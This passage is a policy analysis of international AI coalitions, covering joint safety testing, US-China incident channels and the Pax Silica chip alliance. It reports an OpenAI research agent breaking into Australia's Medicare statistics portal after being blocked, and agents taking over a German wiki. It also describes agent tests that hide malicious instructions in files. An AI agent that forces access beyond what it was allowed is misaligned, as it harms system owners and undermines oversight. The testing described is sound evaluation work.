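The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint pilot test in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public question sets, including school maths problems and a reading test in which some questions have no answer (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

| Institute | Maths score | Reading score | How it set the reading test |
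|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore's team first marked about ten in every 100 of the model's maths answers wrong, while the American team marked fewer than four wrong. The teams compared their code and transcripts and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their software picked out the final answer in different ways. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

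The reading scores differed because the Americans had spent extra time improving their instructions to the model, which scored almost ten points higher for them than for the British. Both scores are valid. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, which matters most if the ability is dangerous, while the British score may be closer to what an ordinary user would see.

If a law required a score of 95 on the maths test, the model would pass in the United States and narrowly fail in the United Kingdom, even after the teams had corrected their methods. States that want to use each other's results therefore have to agree on the test and on how to treat scores close to the pass mark. A state that will never rely on the results does not need to join that agreement.

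### What each member of the network does

The three institutes belong to a network that ten members established in November 2024. In 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has run three joint tests: the 2024 pilot and two larger tests in 2025, one on languages and one on AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools).

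| Member | Main contribution on record |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Helped lead all three tests; led the cybersecurity part of the agent test |
| Singapore | Helped lead all three; ran the fraud and data leakage tests on agents |
| United States | Helped lead the pilot |
| Japan | Helped lead the language and agent tests |
| European Union | Ran some of the cybersecurity tests on agents |
| France | Supplied test tasks and ran its own variations |
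| South Korea | Ran its own variations of the agent test |
| Canada | Took part in the language and agent tests; wrote guidance on what testers should publish |
| Australia | Supplied researchers, including from its national science agency |
| Kenya | Wrote fraud tasks; translated and checked tests in Kiswahili |

The United States is not on the published lists of participants in the language and agent tests. The other members still developed methods, since they could choose models that were already available. Its absence would matter more if they wanted to test an American model before release.

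In July 2026 the members completed their first guide for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's abilities, keep records and make scores comparable, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is public, so other countries can use it without joining.

### Testing languages and agents

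The language test measured how well models follow safety rules when people use languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has detailed sections on nine of these languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

If users can switch languages, a model's safeguards are only as strong as they are in the language where they work worst. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests in English but only 60 percent in Kiswahili. Someone who wants dangerous help can ask in Kiswahili and translate the answer. Even a highly skilled tester would miss this if they tested only in English.

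*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent test. For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the institutes took most of the tasks from public collections and translated them from English into eight languages. Singapore then gave the tasks to two AI models acting as agents. The tools were simulated, so an agent could appear to send money or open a file without causing harm.

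Seventy-nine tasks covered fraud and another 79 covered leaks. Some were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless jobs with a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read. The agent passed these if it ignored the hidden instruction and still did the job, and failed if it refused the whole task.

Two other AI models judged the results, and people then checked the results in every language. The institutes measured how often these models and the people disagreed about whether an agent had passed. One of the models supports only English, according to its developer, so people who spoke the other languages were an important check on it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the world's languages still lack good data and tools for evaluation.

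Seah and colleagues do not name the models they tested, and they treat the scores as less important than the lessons about method. Governments can use the exercise to help design better tests, but not to decide whether to admit a particular product to their markets.

### What small members add

Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. In the previous exercise it had mainly checked the models' answers. But Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models in any of the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise ran them.

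Adan and colleagues distinguish between designing a test and controlling the resources it needs, such as computers, money and access to models. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled only the design were at most partly independent. In the agent test, by contrast, the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Kenya's contribution improves the network's tests, but Kenya might be unable to repeat them if Singapore or Britain stopped helping.

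If a small member left, the network could probably find speakers of that member's language elsewhere. It already tests in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin, although India, Iran and China are not members. The American institute ran the 14-language pilot by itself, but the members concluded from the results that native speakers could make such tests fairer. Those speakers can come from a university or a diaspora, so language alone rarely makes a state a necessary member.

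A small state's government may not trust the test results if it took no part in the testing. For example, if Kenya will use the network's findings to decide which AI products its public services may buy, it has good reason to want a say in the tests.

### What China's absence costs

The network cannot count on early access to Chinese models, and China has not committed to accepting the network's methods. Such a commitment could become less likely. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources. In the same month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before. Participants in a policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the signatories included no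 Western countries and few African ones.

If the two groups choose different tests, each could honestly report that its own developers' models had passed. That would make it very hard to operate a pause that begins only when tests find danger.

There is a fair argument for keeping China out of some of the work. Good tests for dangerous abilities can show others how to bring those abilities out. Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish as much as they can but withhold material such as data on chemical, biological and cyber threats and details of how testers get round safeguards. Members might share less of such material with one another if a rival took part.

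That argument is weaker for ordinary methods, such as how to score an answer or how many attempts to allow. China and the network could agree on these while keeping their most sensitive tests private. The two sides already share some ideas, since participants in the same discussion said that Chinese AI law includes the risk categories of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

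### Bodies that want everyone

The United Nations has a different reason to seek members, which is to include countries that other AI forums leave out. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states with companies, researchers and civil society.

The dialogue drew on the first report of a UN scientific panel whose 40 members come from all five UN regions. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. They declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence.

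The International AI Safety Report and the UN report describe many of the same dangers, and both identify gaps in how risks are measured and reduced before release. Wider membership does not seem to have changed the findings much, perhaps partly because Bengio led both reports. It may have more effect on who accepts them. Several participants in the discussion saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance.

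The dialogue would continue without a small state such as Tonga, but its claim to represent the world would be much weaker if the United States, China or a whole region left. The United States sent a working-level official to Geneva, and participants thought American engagement would improve the chances of progress in any international forum.

Including everyone also makes it harder to agree on priorities. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments' top priority was help building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has a three-year mandate.

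### What the United States and China agreed

At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the term Trump prefers to AI. The fact sheet also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. CBS News reported that the Chinese statement confirmed both plans.

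The fact sheet's sentence on the channel does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one to the other side. Trump also suggested he would not share much. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters.

The results of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are less certain because they come mostly from interviews.

| Reported outcome | Who announced it | What remained unclear |
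|---|---|---|
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump, on NBC | The leaders did not discuss what "minimum" means |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on CNBC | Whether this covers every decision or only major actions |
| Greater cooperation on AI | The Chinese government's account | What form the cooperation would take |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as saying it was "good to have at least minimum guardrails". That sounds more like a shared opinion than an agreement on particular rules.

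Bessent was more specific but inconsistent. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then spoke of "major military actions". If only major actions require human involvement, an AI system might still choose a small target by itself. Xi's call to keep AI under human control fits either version.

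The Chinese account did not mention AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and the White House had not published its own when the article appeared. Both governments announced the September channel in writing, so it has firmer support than anything reported from Shenzhen.

The channel would connect the countries with the most advanced developers. If an American agent accidentally attacked a Chinese network, the channel could help Beijing decide whether the attack was deliberate. It would not help a third country whose computers an agent broke into.

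### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching medical spending and was running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. When the site blocked its access to some information, it found a way to run its own commands on the server. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

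Emails and messages released in parliament show how slowly the news travelled. The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, except the date of the public announcement, which comes from Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
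| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public | 97 |

OpenAI had sent its warning to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Australia belongs to the testing network and has its own AI Safety Institute, but neither helped the warning arrive sooner. The network exists to improve measurement, and the institute had to wait for other parts of the Australian government to pass it on.

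Delay inside the Australian government accounted for only nine of the 92 days. A rule requiring OpenAI to report within three days of discovering a breach would have brought the email forward by almost four weeks. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI is known to have recorded the incident. To shorten that period, developers have to monitor their agents more closely while the agents are working.

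OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts better, but should have spoken sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Who needs a place in incident reporting?

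Few states have frontier developers, but those developers' agents can reach a computer in almost any country. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Australia lost time because OpenAI did not know whom to call. A reporting system therefore needs a few states that can make developers report, and a working contact in every state that might receive a warning.

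Australia plans to solve part of the problem through its own law. Albanese said in November that companies would have to report misbehaving AI and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator could impose large penalties, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* describes the underlying recommendation as only to consider mandatory reporting. The government does not plan to introduce the bill until 2027. For now, companies decide whether to report incidents, though OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

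Australia could pass a law that punishes OpenAI for not reporting incidents, but it could enforce the law only if it found out about them. The evidence is usually in the developer's own records, which the American government is better placed to demand. Any system that needs dependable reports from American developers must therefore include the United States, and the same is true of China for Chinese developers.

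Journalists and employees can fill the gap only occasionally. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) writes that unnamed employees had known for weeks, and that these employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. The company later said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

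The affected state may want secrecy too. While Australian staff were still investigating, the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A short silence makes sense while engineers repair a flaw that others could exploit. But an agency in New Zealand or Canada with similar software would need a warning, and a private arrangement between OpenAI and Australia makes nobody responsible for sending one.

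## Can one coalition pursue several of these aims at once?

A single coalition may not be able to pursue several of these aims at once, because a state that is needed for one aim can be one that has to be kept out for another. Where the aims are compatible, a single group led by the United States, which would strengthen any of the coalitions described so far, would need only one round of summits. A state that wanted one thing from the group might also accept another in return.

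For each aim k, let Nₖ be the states it needs and Xₖ the states it must exclude. One coalition can pursue every aim only if no state is on both kinds of list:

(N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ …) ∩ (X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ …) = ∅.

In the six-state example, denial excludes B and a pause needs B, so no single coalition can do both. One coalition can pursue both denial and a standards club, but the combination is more demanding than either aim alone. Denial alone needs C and either A or D, and the club alone has no necessary member. With B excluded, however, C, D, E and F have only 45 percent of the market, and the club needs 50, so A becomes necessary. The minimal coalitions are A, C and E, or A, C, D and F. This gives A more bargaining power, because the combined coalition would fail without it, although C and D could still continue denial by themselves.

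### What Pax Silica is for

The closest real case is Pax Silica, a grouping that the US State Department launched in December 2025. The department gave it three aims, according to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies*: to reduce "coercive dependencies", to protect the materials and capabilities that AI depends on, and to let aligned countries develop and use the technology at scale.

The first of these is secure supply, meaning members can still get the chips, minerals and energy they need if an outside supplier cuts them off. The second is close to denial, although the department says the group "is not about isolating others". The third is partly an export drive. The Carnegie Endowment notes that some observers see Pax Silica as a club that could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, but Carnegie itself treats the group largely as a way to promote American technology.

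Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, runs Pax Silica. In a January 2026 interview, published as Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), he said he wanted everyone "on the American stack" while keeping the technology from "entities of concern". He acknowledged that exporting a technology reduces its owner's lead.

### Three documents, three lists of states

Seven states signed Pax Silica's founding declaration on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January and India in February. The largest group, which included the Netherlands, Germany, the European Union, Kazakhstan, Panama and several South American countries, joined around a second summit in June. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists 25 signatories by August.

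Other counts differ, mainly because Pax Silica has produced more than one document. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that membership had grown to 35 countries, but also that Bahrain, one of the 35, had not been admitted. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) shows that the 35 had signed a separate statement on AI opportunities. For the declaration itself, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties that week and a total of 22, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) says the State Department's announcement named ten.

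Sources also disagree about when the Netherlands joined. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists it among the original signatories, but KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that the Dutch and the Emiratis attended the launch without signing. The Dutch signed on 24 June 2026, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026).

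| Document | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Build trusted supply chains, coordinate against dumping, protect sensitive technology |
| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | Favour innovation in AI regulation, widen access to computing, explore joint exports of AI technology |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and set up working groups |

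The founding declaration commits its signatories to very little. It has no deadlines, penalties or voting rules. The signatories "declare our shared vision" and "intend to" cooperate more closely. They also recognise the importance of coordinating the enforcement of their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. Each government therefore keeps its own export law, and the Netherlands, for example, could sign without changing any of ASML's export licences.

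Helberg expects more from members than the declaration requires. He told the Hudson Institute that they would have to discuss common definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, partly so that no member's largest port came under a foreign military's control. He also wanted strict safeguards, an approach he called "trust but verify". The United States can attach these conditions to particular projects, whatever the declaration says.

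### Why secure supply needs a longer list

Suppose the members' minerals are enough for 50,000 AI servers a year, their factories can make 80,000, and their power stations can run 100,000. If outsiders cut them off, the number they can build and run is the smallest of the three:

Q = min(M, F, E) = 50,000.

A new member with minerals for another 20,000 servers raises the total to 70,000, and any other state with the same minerals would help just as much. When the aim is denial, a new supplier may achieve nothing if the target can still buy from someone else. A coalition seeking secure supply therefore gains more from adding members steadily. But once its members have minerals for 80,000 servers, more mines add nothing, and it needs a state with factories.

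| States | What they add to secure supply | Their part in protecting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Chile, Kazakhstan | Minerals | Small, unless they receive advanced chips |
| Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Capital and energy | Must prevent leaks from data centres that use American chips |
| Panama | A shipping route | Can help check cargo |
| Singapore | Ports and about a tenth of the world's chips, by Helberg's estimate | Must stop chips from passing through to China |
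| Japan, South Korea | Chipmaking tools and memory | Control exports of both |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Licenses ASML's exports |
| Taiwan | Nearly all leading AI chips | Controls what TSMC makes, and for whom |

Helberg treats these contributions differently. Asked whether countries with close ties to China, such as Kazakhstan, were too much "on the fence" to join, he said probably not, because minerals are less sensitive than semiconductor manufacturing. Kazakhstan, which can sell ore without access to secret chip technology, signed five months later and agreed to set up an economic zone with the United States to secure minerals.

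In January, Helberg said the group had about 76 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity. He didn't say whether that included Taiwan, which had attended the launch only as a guest. The figure covers all kinds of chips, so it doesn't show how many AI chips the members could make. Without TSMC, they would have trouble making leading-edge processors in large numbers, even if they had many mines.

### The ten signatories in San Francisco

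On 15 November 2026, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed it. Tulsa Today reprinted the full text with the State Department's list of signatories, and Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) names the same ten.

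The new declaration defines sensitive technologies as those that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories. The definition includes the means of production for AI supply chains, so it seems to cover ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. But the signatories don't include the Netherlands, which licenses exports of those machines, or Taiwan, where most of those factories are located.

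The Dutch absence probably doesn't mean that the Netherlands refused to sign. The ten are also the first ten states to sign the original declaration, and they met at an event for founders. Germany and the European Union, which joined in June, are also missing. Whether the Dutch later accept the same definition will show more about their position than their absence in November does.

Taiwan's position is harder to change because many governments avoid signing agreements with it as a state. Van Gerven (2026), in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, writes only that Taiwan has expressed support for Pax Silica. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts Taiwan in the group, alongside 24 countries and the European Union. He describes a "hub-and-spoke" design, in which the United States signs a separate agreement with each partner. Such an agreement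 could cover Taiwan's factories without asking Chile or India to take a position on Taiwan's status, but it would tie Taiwan only to the United States.

### Does a loose group build trust?

Bean, who mostly supports Pax Silica, reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in its membership. A defender could reply that a strict treaty would have kept out the Dutch and the EU, and that officials who work together on small projects may later accept firmer rules.

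The first year gives this reply some support. In January Helberg said the members needed a shared understanding of sensitive technology, and in November ten of them put one in writing. They also resolved to create working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on AI security. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* quotes an Israeli official who called this a step towards practical cooperation.

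Writing after the June summit, Bean found few tangible results beyond a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot shipping platform in Panama. Nothing the members have signed has yet required them to refuse a sale or open their records.

The United States has kept acting alone. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that it released the rule on remote access to advanced chips on the day the ten signed in San Francisco. The rule requires licences for chips going to Singapore, a founding member. Singapore might have expected an exemption if a year of cooperation had created much trust over chips.

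### Where the aims collide

**China as target and partner.** Denial keeps advanced chips from China, while a lasting pause needs China's agreement and inspectors in its data centres. Pax Silica resembles a denial coalition, and Beijing has recognised this. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to the San Francisco Declaration by rejecting "exclusive groupings". Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen four days after the signing and discussed AI. Denial evidently does not prevent talks, but the vague "minimum guardrails" that Trump reported afterwards fall far short of a pause.

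Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma signed Pax Silica for the Netherlands on the same trip to Washington on which he objected to the MATCH Act, a bill that could impose American controls on ASML. Van Gerven quotes him as calling "cooperation by force" undesirable. The House committee had already approved the bill, so the threat didn't keep the Dutch from joining. But signing required little of them, and they had waited for the EU to move first.

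The United States may later need Dutch help with other aims. A verified agreement would use records of where ASML has delivered machines, and a standards club would work much better with the EU, in which the Netherlands has a vote. Washington can stop a machine by withholding American parts, but it can't use those parts to make European regulators accept an American test result. Coercion over machines may therefore achieve denial but make these other aims harder, although the evidence so far shows Dutch annoyance and no withdrawal of help.

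**Safety rules and growth.** The June statement commits its signatories to regulation that favours innovation. Helberg said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", The National reports. In January he had called differences over AI and software the biggest obstacle to working with the EU, whose AI Act he thinks will prevent Europe from having an AI industry. The European Commission nevertheless signed the founding declaration, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives supply chains and competitiveness as the reasons. The two sides could cooperate on chips because the declaration did not require them to agree on AI safety. The coalition could lose the United States by adding strict safety standards to the declaration, or the EU by adding a promise of light regulation.

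**Exports and leaks.** Every state that buys advanced chips adds customers for American companies and perhaps another route for smugglers. Suppose each such state has a 5 percent chance per year of becoming a route, independently of the others. The chance of at least one route among n states is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With seven states the chance of a leak is 30 percent, and with 25 it is 72 percent. Better checks can outweigh this increase. If they reduced each state's chance of leaking to 1 percent, a group of 25 would have a 22 percent chance of a leak, which is lower than the chance for seven states without the better checks.

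G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has proposed a system of this kind. According to Middle East AI News, it would continuously show where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The proposal would be more convincing if someone other than G42 could check the records, since the company would be reporting on its own data centres.

Keeping a country out doesn't necessarily close a chip route either. Malaysia has not joined Pax Silica, but chips already go there. Pax Pass, the Panama shipping platform, would verify cargo and speed it through for trusted partners. Bean says a second phase would include Indonesia, which is also outside the group, and that tracking shipments could help enforce export controls. Admitting a transit state may reduce leaks if membership brings inspections as well as faster shipping.

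**Denial and supply.** China can respond to chip restrictions by withholding minerals. Helberg said that many American companies began to examine their supply chains only after China introduced export controls. A coalition that wants to deny China chips for long therefore has a reason to find other sources of minerals first. Until it does, each new chip restriction could expose its members to the kind of shortage Pax Silica is supposed to prevent.

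American policy on denial has also been inconsistent. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* pointed out that, in the same week Pax Silica launched, Washington announced it would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Allies may reasonably ask why they should give up sales that the United States allows its own firms to make.

### Could denial lead to a pause?

Denial and a pause may be compatible if denial comes first. While the coalition controls chips that China wants, it can offer them in return for limits on training. If China could buy chips freely, it would lose nothing by refusing those limits. The MIRI draft also relies on control of chips, since its members would cut off states that stayed outside.

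The offer of foreign chips becomes less valuable to China as its own chip industry improves. Suppose access to those chips is worth 10 units a year to China now, that this value falls by a fifth each year, and that China would lose 6 units a year by accepting a pause.

| Year of the offer | Value of access | Would China accept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 8.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 6.4 | Yes |
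| 4 | 5.1 | No |

These numbers are invented, but this kind of decline has begun in chipmaking tools. Chinese firms are taking a growing share of their home market, and denial may speed this up.

A pause would also make the reward less valuable, because China wants advanced chips partly to train frontier models, which it could no longer do. It would still want them for running existing models and for scientific computing.

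The coalition must also be willing to offer China chips after years of arguing that such sales endanger its members' security, and Chinese leaders would have to believe the sales would continue. As long as the American president refuses to slow AI development, chip controls protect a lead but do nothing to bring about a pause. Withholding chips gives a future American government something to trade, but that government would have to make the trade before China can do without them.

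### Four institutions instead of one

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, avoids some of these conflicts by giving different jobs to different groups.

| Institution | Who would take part | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Each state with frontier developers | Assess risks before large training runs, and test models before release |
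| International AI Agency | Probably US allies, without China | Set safeguards, monitor companies and data centres, share benefits |
| Secure Chips Agreement | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Refuse large quantities of advanced chips to states that don't meet the safeguards |
| Joint frontier project | United States and allies | Train the most advanced models together under tight security |

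The chip agreement needs so few members because many stages of the supply chain have only one to three companies, and nearly all of these are in the five states. It would start with a register of advanced chips, which could rely on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would come next, followed by security features in the chips. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last phase. Belfield argues that states can't easily prepare for this by stockpiling, because new generations of chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive.

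Under this design, members don't all have to serve every aim. A state could follow the agency's safeguards without making chips, and the five suppliers could control exports without first agreeing on every detail of AI regulation. The agreement would also let a state buy the most advanced chips once it met the safeguards. Under present policy, a Chinese company can't regain access to those chips by proving that it trains its models safely.

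But China might never get the chance to qualify. Belfield expects the agency to exclude it because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and fears of espionage. Only states that take part in the agency could import the chips, so the members' offer to China would mean little unless the agency certified outsiders or admitted China on special terms.

The agreement would also be hard to enforce against its own members. If the United States ignored the safeguards, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off the country that designs most AI chips and supplies parts for ASML's machines. The agency would promote frontier AI as well as make it safer, so development would not pause even if China became a full member.

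Some of the plan's assumptions are already out of date. In 2024 Belfield cited assessments that smuggling was fairly small, but Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that it is not. This gives the coalition more reason to start with the register and less reason to expect the five suppliers to control access by themselves.

### One club with three duties

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) assigns the main tasks to one club led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries, and jointly use their control of the chip supply to keep outsiders from undercutting them.

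The combination addresses a common complaint about export controls, that poorer countries must accept a hierarchy and get nothing in return. A state without developers would have a reason to join, and its customers would increase the influence of the club's safety rules. Members can also share benefits without sharing chips, by providing access to finished models through their own data centres. This can reduce leaks as the club grows.

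The club would still exclude China unless its members agreed to admit it, so it doesn't resolve the conflict between denial and a pause. It would also make all three of its duties depend on the same few states. The Netherlands could hold up safety rules because the club needed its machines, and an American government that disliked regulation could leave and take most of the chip design industry with it. A gained the same position in the six-state example when one coalition tried to do two jobs. With Belfield's separate institutions, one could fail while the others continued.

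### Starting small and widening

A staged agreement begins with a few states and admits others later, so fewer governments have to agree at first. Its designers still have to choose whether to begin with allies or rivals.

Starting with allies is easier. The five chip suppliers already cooperate to some extent, and the international testing network gives them a place to work on common methods. But an allied group that spends years denying chips to China may design its rules for that purpose, and China may build its own suppliers and institutions in the meantime. The World AI Cooperation Organization shows that China can form a group too.

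Starting with the United States and China, as the MIRI draft does, immediately removes the conflict over China. But the suppliers and host states would have to accept rules that two larger powers wrote, and pay part of the cost. The Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act suggests how these states might respond if the United States and China together told ASML what to sell.

Belfield uses nuclear energy as a precedent for gradual growth. The International Atomic Energy Agency began in 1957 with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it did not agree on its model for wider inspections until the early 1970s. About 92 percent of UN members now belong to it. This history supports starting with modest duties, but it is weaker support for starting without the main rival, because the Soviet Union was a member from the beginning.

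It also took more than a decade. Chinese developers are about seven months behind American ones, so a coalition that needs ten years to bring them in could not help with a danger that appears in two. Adding members in stages works better for supply projects and testing, where each new member contributes immediately, than for a pause, where a single major developer outside the coalition can undo the others' progress.

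An allied group could reduce the risk of closing itself off by publishing its admission conditions at the start. It might promise to sell a specified class of chips to any state that registers its large data centres, admits inspectors and keeps training below an agreed limit. China could then judge the value of joining, and the members would have to decide whether to admit it. Pax Silica has published no such conditions, and its newest declaration refers to "hostile actors" without explaining how a state could stop being one.
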